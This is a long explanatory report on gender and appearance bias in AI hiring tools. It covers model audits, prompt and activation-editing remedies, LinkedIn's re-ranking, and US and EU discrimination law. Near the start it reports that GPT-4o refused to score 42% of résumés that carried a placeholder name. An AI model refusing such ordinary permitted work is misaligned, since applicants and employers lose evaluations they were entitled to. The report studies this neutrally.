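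The gap had to disappear once the names were removed, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The models still scored the identical copies differently in 17% of pairs, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that makes answers most repeatable. For any one candidate, this random variation can easily be larger than an average gap of 0.16 points.

The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained it. An employer whose software treated a missing score as a rejection would have lost those applicants. A plainer label might avoid this, since the models Rozado tested chose women and men equally often when he labeled the candidates "Candidate A" and "Candidate B".

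Résumés can reveal gender and race even without a name. Parasurama and Sedoc had to delete the 40,000 features most indicative of gender to make a program barely able to tell women's résumés from men's. Deleting that much would probably also remove much of the information about skills. In a test of racial bias, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added one line stating membership of a college's alumni technology network. Several models then favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white ones, though the colleges' prestige may also have influenced the results.

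Some proxies for gender come from people's behavior rather than their résumés. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021) reports that LinkedIn's matching software left out members' names, ages, genders and races, but ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. Men tend to apply for jobs beyond their qualifications and to pursue recruiters more actively, so the software referred more men than women for open roles.

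Photographs are the easiest case to correct because they contain little that an employer needs when scoring candidates. Adding them changed GPT-4o's slight preference for women as construction labourers to a preference for men.

### Telling the model to ignore gender

An employer that uses a commercial language model usually can't change the model but can change its instructions. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. One, from an earlier study, was to avoid discrimination in either direction. They added each instruction to prompts that asked whether to interview a candidate, using 111 real IT résumés.

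This seemed to work in a plain prompt, where four open models showed gaps of less than two percentage points between Black and white candidates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B (2025) rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

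Women gained in the same way, though usually by less, and the gaps for the two traits reached 12 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size without those phrases.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the researchers asked the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gap disappeared. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it came back. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by becoming more selective. The experiment shows that the four instructions were not enough, but not how large the gaps would have been without them, because every prompt contained one.

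Hoffstedde and colleagues did include that comparison, instructing the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average lead fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gap shrank somewhat for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and grew for Llama 3.3. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might work better.

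*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two other prompt additions on older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 (both 2023). One asked the model to give its reasons, and the other told it to uphold the company's diversity, equity and inclusion values by evaluating everyone fairly. The models saw 120 résumés under various names and pronouns. Without either addition, they were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less money.

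Neither addition reliably reduced the bias. They helped most with pay, where the models favoured men. Asking for reasons also made the models stricter with everyone, cutting the share of candidates they hired by 15% to 40%. Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias by how confidently a statistical test could detect a gap, which is a poor guide to the gap's size, so a prompt could have narrowed some gaps without counting as a success.

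Instructions probably fail because the name is still in the prompt. The model forms an internal representation of the candidate's gender anyway, and the instruction is only meant to keep the model from acting on it.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks tried removing the representation instead, by shifting the model's internal numbers to a midpoint along the gender direction, which separates texts about women from texts about men. They calculated:

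v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the model's list of numbers at some point in the résumé, u is the gender direction, v·u is v's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the average positions for women and men. If texts about women average 3 and texts about men average 7, the edit moves every candidate to 5 along that direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers applied the edit throughout the résumé and at every layer of the model, and did the same for race.

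The edit nearly closed the gaps in interview rates. It also reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had derived the direction from texts that signalled race in other ways. Its main advantage over deletion is that it can neutralise a proxy nobody thought to remove. An earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two small models removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly with new prompts.

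The edit's side effects varied by model. The table shows the share of candidates each model recommended for interview in the realistic setting and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Recommended, before → after the edit | MMLU score, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (2025) | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
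| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in recommendations mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation seems incomplete for the smaller Gemma 3 model. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart, raising the lower group to match the higher one adds only 6 points to the average, but this model's average rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more lenient overall, so an employer would have to choose a new cutoff.

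Few employers can currently use this method because it requires direct access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't give their customers. The tests also used only IT résumés, without detailed job descriptions. Nobody has yet shown that the edit removes a preference for women in nursing as well as it removes one in IT.

### Re-ranking the list

Re-ranking changes the order of candidates without changing their scores. LinkedIn introduced it in its search tool for recruiters in 2018. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method. The software calculates p, a group's share of the candidates who match the search. It then requires the number from that group in the first k places to be at least p × k rounded down and at most p × k rounded up.

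Suppose ten people match a search, four of them women. The software fills the ranking one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

| Place | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
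| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.90 | Joanna, 0.86 |
| 4 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.90 |
| 5 | Joanna, 0.86 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 6 | Man, 0.84 | Man, 0.88 |
| 7 | Woman, 0.82 | Man, 0.84 |
| 8 | Woman, 0.80 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 9 | Man, 0.70 | Man, 0.70 |
| 10 | Woman, 0.60 | Woman, 0.60 |

Men take the first two places on their scores. At the third place, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the list must include at least one woman, and Joanna Pryce moves up from fifth. The fifth place must go to a second woman. The order within each gender never changes.

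LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received re-ranked lists. The share of searches that met the minimum at every position in the list rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users. The test suggests that recruiters were as happy with the new lists as with the old ones, but it didn't measure who was hired or how well they did the job.

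Geyik and colleagues considered correcting the training data or the model but found re-ranking more practical. It works with any scoring model and can run after other steps that change the list, such as removing people who already work for the recruiter's company. They found it easier than removing gender from the data, because many other features carry the same information.

The method reproduces whatever gender balance the search returns. If mechanical engineers who match a search are 11.2% women, as in the US workforce, the rule doesn't require a woman until the ninth place. If nurses who match are 12.7% men, it doesn't require a man until the eighth. It also doesn't help a woman whom the scoring model has marked down relative to other women, perhaps for listing a softball team. LinkedIn's version can't guarantee the minimum for more than three groups, so it could fail if an employer wanted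 to balance gender and age together.

LinkedIn probably still re-ranks by gender. In searches from December 2024 to May 2025, Behzad and colleagues found a shortage of women on the first page that faded by about the hundredth place, as it would under a re-ranking rule. The rule's rounding can't fully explain the shortage, though. In searches repeated over five days, women also dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 places at a rate about 7 percentage points higher than men's.

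The first page of results may be becoming more important. LinkedIn now sells an AI agent, Hiring Assistant, that searches for candidates. Its early users reviewed 62% fewer profiles, according to a LinkedIn analysis reported by HR Brew (2025).

In August 2021, LinkedIn also gave recruiters the option to replace candidates' photographs with an avatar and their names with four random letters (Maurer, 2021, *New LinkedIn Feature Aims to Help Recruiters Reduce Bias When Sourcing*). The option doesn't change the order of the list, and recruiters have to switch it on, so those who most need it may be the least likely to use it. Another feature alerts recruiters when a gender is underrepresented in their search and suggests broader criteria, although Behzad and colleagues never saw it appear.

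### Changing the data or the objective

If a model learned its bias from unbalanced records or an unsuitable goal, the most direct remedy is to change the records or the goal. A developer can add examples from the underrepresented group, remove features unrelated to the job, or train the model to predict something else. LinkedIn's early bias came largely from the goal. A model that predicts who will answer a recruiter favors eager candidates, and dropping that goal would remove their advantage. LinkedIn had a commercial reason to keep the goal, since recruiters don't want lists of people who never reply.

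Better data don't always help. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that suggests profiles similar to the one a member is viewing. The feature ranks people much as a recruiting tool does, though it isn't one. Women formed more connections than men who received the same score, so the model was underrating women. The profiles in the training data were 45% women, which ruled out a simple shortage of examples as the cause. The researchers then tested several remedies on stored data.

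| Remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Add many more facts about members | 13.1% |
| Add only the facts that best reduced the gap | 10.7% |
| Add gender as an input | 2.8% |
| Adjust the final scores separately for women and men | 0% |

The adjustment in the last row, called calibration, makes a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance of success for both genders. In a live test, it improved the product by LinkedIn's own measure, increasing clicks and other actions on the suggested profiles by 2%. Women accepted 23.4% of the resulting connection requests, compared with 20.3% before, and reported slightly fewer of them as unwanted.

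Calibration depends on the outcome it uses. Suppose the pump manufacturer's recruiters called back 5% of women and 10% of equally qualified men. A model perfectly calibrated to those callbacks would give Joanna a score of 0.05 and John 0.10, reproducing the recruiters' prejudice. An employer would have to calibrate against a less biased outcome, such as later job performance, which it knows only for the people it hired.

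Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can preserve the status quo. They propose using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who may be qualified but about whom the model has too little data. If those people do well, the next version of the model learns from their results. A hiring tool could do the same with applicants just below the cutoff, and so collect evidence about how people it would normally reject perform. This wouldn't require using gender.

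### Using gender to correct for gender

A scoring model shouldn't need a candidate's gender, but an auditor does. An employer that never records gender can't calculate an impact ratio, and re-ranking or calibration also requires each candidate's gender. The usual solution is to keep the data separate. By default, LinkedIn's engineers can't read members' demographic details, but a developer can run a model through a system that holds the details and returns only the fairness measurements.

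Auditors can also work out the true gap from imperfect data, for example when a system deliberately mislabels a known share of people to protect their privacy. Correcting the ranking requires more accurate labels, because a wrong label gives a person the wrong score. LinkedIn therefore refuses to use deliberately mislabeled data for corrections. That limits its coverage, because many members haven't stated their gender.

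People disagree about whether to use gender in ranking, even when the data is accurate. Supporters argue that ignoring gender can be unfair. If women with a score of 0.50 succeed as often as men with 0.60, a gender-blind ranking requires women to be better than men to reach the same place. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that calibration is a form of equal treatment because it gives a score the same meaning for everyone, and that leaving a known error in place also does harm. They would use gender only after other remedies had failed, and then make the smallest change that works.

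The objection is that two people with the same record would get different scores because of their gender. If Joanna and John submit identical applications, a program calibrated in women's favour puts her ahead of him, so it would fail a paired audit by design. Re-ranking can also deprive a particular person of an interview. In the ten-candidate list, a recruiter who calls the first three people would have called the man who scored 0.90, but after re-ranking calls Joanna, who scored 0.86. He might reasonably ask why he should lose out because of a bias he didn't cause. LinkedIn's researchers note that law and policy provide no clear process for using demographic data in this way.

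Whether a correction is justified depends largely on why men scored higher. Calibration corrects a measured error, since the developer has compared scores with outcomes. LinkedIn's re-ranking instead assumes that everyone who meets the search criteria is qualified, so that a group's low places reflect a fault in the score. That assumption is plausible when the scores are 0.90 and 0.86 and part of the score measures eagerness to reply. It is much less plausible if the score reflects relevant experience that the women in that pool lack.

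The argument also applies when the scores disadvantage men. Many recent language models slightly favour women, so a gender-based correction would lower women's scores. In nursing, re-ranking would move men up if their scores were too low. Anyone who defends such corrections as a way to make scores accurate has to accept them in these cases too, while someone who wants to bring more women into engineering needs a different justification.

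## What does discrimination law say about gender and looks in hiring?

An employer in the United States or the European Union may not rank women lower because they are women, whether a manager or a program draws up the list. The law is less settled when a program lowers a candidate's score for listing a softball team or having a career gap. Neither US federal law nor EU law bans discrimination based on looks as such, though a few states, cities and countries do.

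The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with at least 15 employees and bars discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without a job-related justification.

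### Disparate treatment and stereotypes

In 1982, Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which postponed her candidacy. One partner had called her "macho", another had suggested a course at charm school, and a third advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted such remarks as evidence of sex discrimination. Four of the justices reasoned that an employer can't require aggressiveness for a job and then object to it in women. A ranking program would put a woman in the same position if it marked her down for forceful language that it rewarded in a man.

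In 1991 Congress made these cases easier to win. An applicant now has to show only that sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors contributed. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, it has still broken the law, but it doesn't have to pay her damages or hire her.

An employer can't defend sex discrimination by showing that the generalisation behind it is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city utility required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court agreed that they do, but ruled against the utility because Title VII protects individuals rather than groups. So even if the pump manufacturer's records showed that men stayed longer in engineering jobs, it couldn't lower Joanna's score for being a woman.

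Men have the same protection as women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else. A man could therefore sue over a language model that favours women, as many recent ones slightly do.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test for causation as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes, which is what a paired audit does. But disparate treatment also requires intent to discriminate, which is harder to prove when an employer uses software. An employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot may not know that the model reacts to first names, and courts haven't settled whether the model's reaction counts as the employer's own. An employer that kept using the tool after an audit revealed the reaction would have a much weaker defense.

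### Jobs that require one sex

Title VII lets an employer hire by sex where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. It has no such exception for race.

Employers have often cited customers' preferences to justify hiring only one sex. Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant at Pan American World Airways, which hired only women for the job. The trial court accepted the airline's evidence that passengers preferred women and that women were better at reassuring them. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that an airline's essential business is to carry passengers safely and that employing men wouldn't undermine it. Customers' preferences could count only if the company couldn't perform its primary function without following them. Ten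 years later, a federal court in Texas rejected a similar argument from Southwest Airlines, which had built its advertising around female flight attendants.

Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, allow the exception when, for example, authenticity requires casting an actor or an actress. Some courts have also accepted patients' privacy as a reason to hire one sex for intimate care. A general belief that women make better nannies wouldn't be enough, and neither would a client's preference for male engineers.

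### Disparate impact

Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general tests for its better jobs. Neither requirement was closely related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers far more often than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that such requirements could violate Title VII even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

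Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less impact.

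If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the applicant may challenge the process as a whole. This matters when nobody can break a model's score down into reasons.

The rule has helped women challenge physical job requirements. Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state said the job needed strength, but it offered no evidence linking height and weight to strength. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court struck the requirement down, though it let Alabama keep women out of jobs that involved close contact with inmates at its violent maximum-security prisons for men.

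Hiring enough women overall doesn't excuse a biased step in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed Black employees who had failed a promotion test to sue, even though the state ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white ones. An employer therefore can't defend a ranking that screens out women on the grounds that its recruiters favour the women who get through.

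### Four designs under the same rules

The table applies these rules to four ways of handling gender in a candidate ranking.

| Design | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact | Exception for jobs that require one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score uses gender | Unlawful | The applicant doesn't need this claim | Could excuse it, for very few jobs |
| The score uses a proxy | Unlawful if the employer chose the proxy to exclude one sex | The usual claim; the employer must justify the proxy | Rarely relevant, since the employer's defence is that the proxy relates to the job |
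| The screen only displays gender or a photograph | Lawful until a recruiter acts on it | Possible if the display produces a gap | Same narrow scope |
| The ranking adjusts for gender to balance the list | Unlawful unless a narrow defence applies | Fear of such a claim justifies the adjustment only with strong evidence | No help, since balance isn't a requirement of the job |

Using a proxy can count as disparate treatment or disparate impact, depending on why the employer uses it. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the Supreme Court treated a company's refusal to hire women with preschool children, when it hired men with them, as sex discrimination, even though most of the people in the job were women. A program that marks down everyone with a fourteen-month employment gap treats Joanna and John alike. Joanna would need to show that the rule rejects more women, and the company would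 then have to explain how the gap is relevant to hiring an engineer.

Showing a candidate's gender is legal in itself. The EEOC's guidelines have long allowed employers to ask applicants whether they are male or female, or "Mr., Mrs. or Miss", if they ask in good faith and for a nondiscriminatory purpose. But if recruiters see photographs and then choose fewer women, the photographs help to prove that the recruiters knew each candidate's gender, and the employer has to explain why they needed to know it.

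Balancing the list carries the most legal risk of the common remedies. A 1991 provision of Title VII bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of sex. If a court considers a program's score to be a test, calibrating scores separately for women and men looks much like the practice Congress banned. Moving Joanna from fifth place to third may be no safer, because it changes the result even if her score stays the same.

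The best precedent for such a preference is *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 in an interview to her 73. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and its plan treated sex as one factor among several. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion. The agency was choosing among people it considered qualified, under a temporary plan for jobs that had excluded women, so a rule that rebalances every search for every job would be much harder to defend.

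The Supreme Court narrowed employers' options further in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. To discard results for this reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A federal appeals court later applied the same reasoning to decisions based on sex.

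Employers have more legal freedom to change a hiring tool before they use it than after they see its results. The majority in *Ricci* wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer that removes softball team membership from a scoring model because it is irrelevant to engineering is therefore on much safer legal ground than one that moves individual women up the ranking after seeing it.

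### The dispute over disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. According to the Justice Department, Trump objected in the order that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, reported that the EEOC would halt its investigations into disparate-impact claims.

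The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office accepts that the statute provides for disparate-impact claims, though press accounts have described the opinion as finding that disparate impact conflicts with Title VII. It argues that the EEOC's guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution because they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, which pushes employers to hire by race. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

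To do that, they would change each step of a case. The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap. Tests and other selection procedures would be presumed to be job-related, so an employer would lose only if its practice had no plausible connection to the job. Any alternative would have to be equally effective, including in cost.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's program rewards unbroken employment and selects 30% of women and 60% of men. On the traditional reading, the company must produce evidence that a career gap matters for engineers. Under the opinion, it could probably say that people with gaps may no longer know current methods. Joanna would then have to prove that the company could choose engineers just as well, at no greater cost, without counting gaps.

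She could often do that more easily with software than with human judgment, because an expert can remove a feature and measure the effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with names and gendered words in online biographies. But the expert would need access to the model and data on who did the job well.

The effect on hiring tools could be large. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether pymetrics' games predict job performance, and they cite researchers who doubt that such scores can predict it. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer whose game-based tool had an adverse impact would have to validate it. The Office of Legal Counsel counted up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study, and its lawyers consider that burden unlawful.

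On July 1, a group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and on a 2026 voting-rights case about drawing electoral districts. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal guardrails that make employers check automated tools.

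The former officials have the stronger argument about the text, because Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with that word. The constitutional argument is more serious for race than for sex, because courts apply a stricter test to government policies that classify people by race. But the Supreme Court narrowed liability for discriminatory results in the voting-rights case, and it may do the same for employment.

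For now, the opinion binds neither the courts nor private plaintiffs, and Title VII still contains the 1991 rule. What has changed is the federal government's own conduct:

- At the end of June the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. This makes balancing a list by gender riskier, although *Johnson* remains in force.
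- In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to remove employers' reporting requirements, under which large employers have reported their workforces by job category, race and sex.
- On July 31 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted the guidelines on selection procedures from its own hiring rules.
- The EEOC has prepared to rescind those guidelines, which are the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported a planned final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In October the proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

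Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 New York wrote disparate impact into its Human Rights Law, and New Jersey adopted detailed regulations on it. In his order, the president told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules. That would be hard to establish, because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require something it forbids. An employer with staff in several states may therefore have to meet the disparate impact standard whatever the EEOC does.

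### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case on ranking software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within minutes of his applying. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools.

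Accounts of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* disagree on whether it includes sex discrimination because the claims have changed. Judge Rita Lin's 2024 order lists race, age and disability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the plaintiffs asked in November 2025 to add three people and claims of sex discrimination under both Title VII and California law, and the judge allowed the late amendment. But the group she has preliminarily certified covers only age claims, so women who want to sue over sex discrimination can't yet rely on it.

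Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. The judge rejected the theory that it was an employment agency, since the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) describes both rulings). An agent can be liable under Title VII, and hiring one doesn't release the employer from liability.

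On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed the claims under California law to proceed. They included claims by applicants who lived elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, a vendor is directly liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not. The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. If that argument succeeds, lawyers could also argue that a gap like Joanna's is a proxy for motherhood.

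Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits. That would be a defense to a claim of disparate treatment, but a tool can ignore gender and still have a disparate impact. On July 6 the judge refused to let the company appeal early her ruling that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

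At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a claim, so none of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. Proving the allegations may be difficult, because the judge has also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The company must still hand over its reports on the make-up of its own workforce, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The privilege ruling gives vendors a reason to run their audits through lawyers, which would leave applicants and independent researchers with even less to examine.

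### Equal treatment in the European Union

EU law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Directive 2006/54/EC, which member states must write into national law, bans treating someone less favourably because of their sex in selection criteria and recruitment at every level. It also bans neutral rules that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. "Necessary" is a more demanding standard than the one the US Justice Department now proposes.

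The EU rules suit opaque software better in two respects. An applicant doesn't have to prove fault or intent, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990), which concerned an employer that refused to hire a pregnant woman. And once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the court applied a version of this rule to a pay system that employees couldn't understand, holding that if women earned less on average, the employer had to show that the system was fair. A rejected applicant could make the same argument about a ranking that nobody can explain, though she would first need some evidence of a gap. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a refusal to tell her anything can count against the employer.

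Under EU law, an employer may require one sex only where it is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". The Court of Justice has drawn a fairly clear line on preferences for women. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a German rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on a man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a less qualified woman for a professorship. LinkedIn's re-ranking can put a woman ahead of a man with a higher score, which would be hard to justify under these cases unless the employer could show that candidates with such scores are equally qualified. Using gender to break ties, with a person reviewing each case, would be easier to defend.

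### Looks

US federal law usually allows employers to prefer attractive candidates, as long as they don't apply the preference differently by sex or another protected trait. Darlene Jespersen, a bartender at a casino in Reno, lost her job when she refused to wear make-up. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against her because the casino had grooming rules for men too and she hadn't shown that the women's rules were more burdensome. A ranking tool may be easier to challenge. If women's looks affected its results more than men's did, as happened with the vision-language models in the beauty-filter test, a woman could argue that her looks counted for more because of her sex.

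Some places go further than federal law. Michigan has banned discrimination by height and weight since 1976, and New York City since 2023. The District of Columbia bans discrimination by "personal appearance", including dress and grooming, although employers may set uniform standards for a reasonable business purpose. An employer that scores faces for jobs there therefore takes a legal risk it wouldn't take in most of the country. More than 20 states protect hair textures and styles associated with race.

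France has listed physical appearance among the protected traits in its labour code since 2001. In 2012 its highest civil court ruled for a waiter whom a restaurant had dismissed for wearing earrings at work. The restaurant had written that it couldn't accept earrings on a man who served customers, and the court found discrimination based on appearance linked to sex. EU law doesn't protect appearance. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a case about a Danish childminder allegedly dismissed for obesity, the Court of Justice found no general ban on obesity discrimination, though severe obesity can qualify as a disability.

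Since July 2019, South Korea has barred employers with at least 30 workers from requiring applicants to state their appearance, height or weight where the job doesn't call for it. Violations carry a fine of up to 5 million won. The provision doesn't mention photographs, which many companies still require.

### Photographs

No US federal statute prohibits employers from collecting applicants' photographs. The EEOC advises employers not to ask applicants for a photograph, and to wait until a candidate has accepted an offer if they need one for identification. The advice is sensible because a rejected applicant could cite a photograph as evidence that the recruiter knew her sex, race or age.

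But the advice covers only photographs that employers request, and recruiters also see faces on professional networks and in recorded interviews. Title VII applies to what the employer does with these images, so the simplest precaution is to exclude them from scoring and hide them from recruiters until someone needs to verify the candidate's identity.

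## What do the rules written for automated hiring add?

Discrimination law helps a job applicant only after a tool has harmed her, and only if she finds out. Separate rules for hiring software are meant to work earlier, by requiring developers to test their tools and employers to disclose that they use them. So far the rules have produced more disclosure than testing. The strictest requirements, in the EU, don't start until December 2027, and many employers ignore New York City's requirement to publish audit results for women and men.

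| Rule | Applies from | Does it require a check for gender bias? | What must the applicant be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for hiring tools | December 2027 | Yes, by the developer | That the employer uses the tool on them |
| EU data protection law on automated decisions | May 2018 | No | That a decision is automated, and the logic behind it |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yes, an independent audit every year | That the employer will use the tool, and what it assesses |
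| California's civil rights regulations | October 2025 | No, but a court can consider testing | Nothing |
| Illinois, AI in employment | January 2026 | No, but discriminatory effects are unlawful | That the employer uses AI |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027 | No | That the employer uses the tool, and its role in a rejection |

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes tools that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or target job advertisements as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A tool that does only minor preparatory work can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their traits normally counts as profiling. Under draft guidelines from 2026, a tool may be high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice, if it materially influences the decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission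 publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

The developer of a high-risk tool must look for biases in its data that could lead to illegal discrimination, and correct them. It must also document the tool, record its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign trained staff to that oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Developers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, and nothing requires them to publish selection rates for women and men.

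The Act also expects overseers to be aware that people rely too much on software, but the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support their recruiters' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

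The delay may matter less than an exemption for older tools. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release a ranking tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Replacing the language model behind the tool would probably count as a significant change, but that depends on how regulators interpret the term.

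### Faces, emotions and sensitive data in the EU

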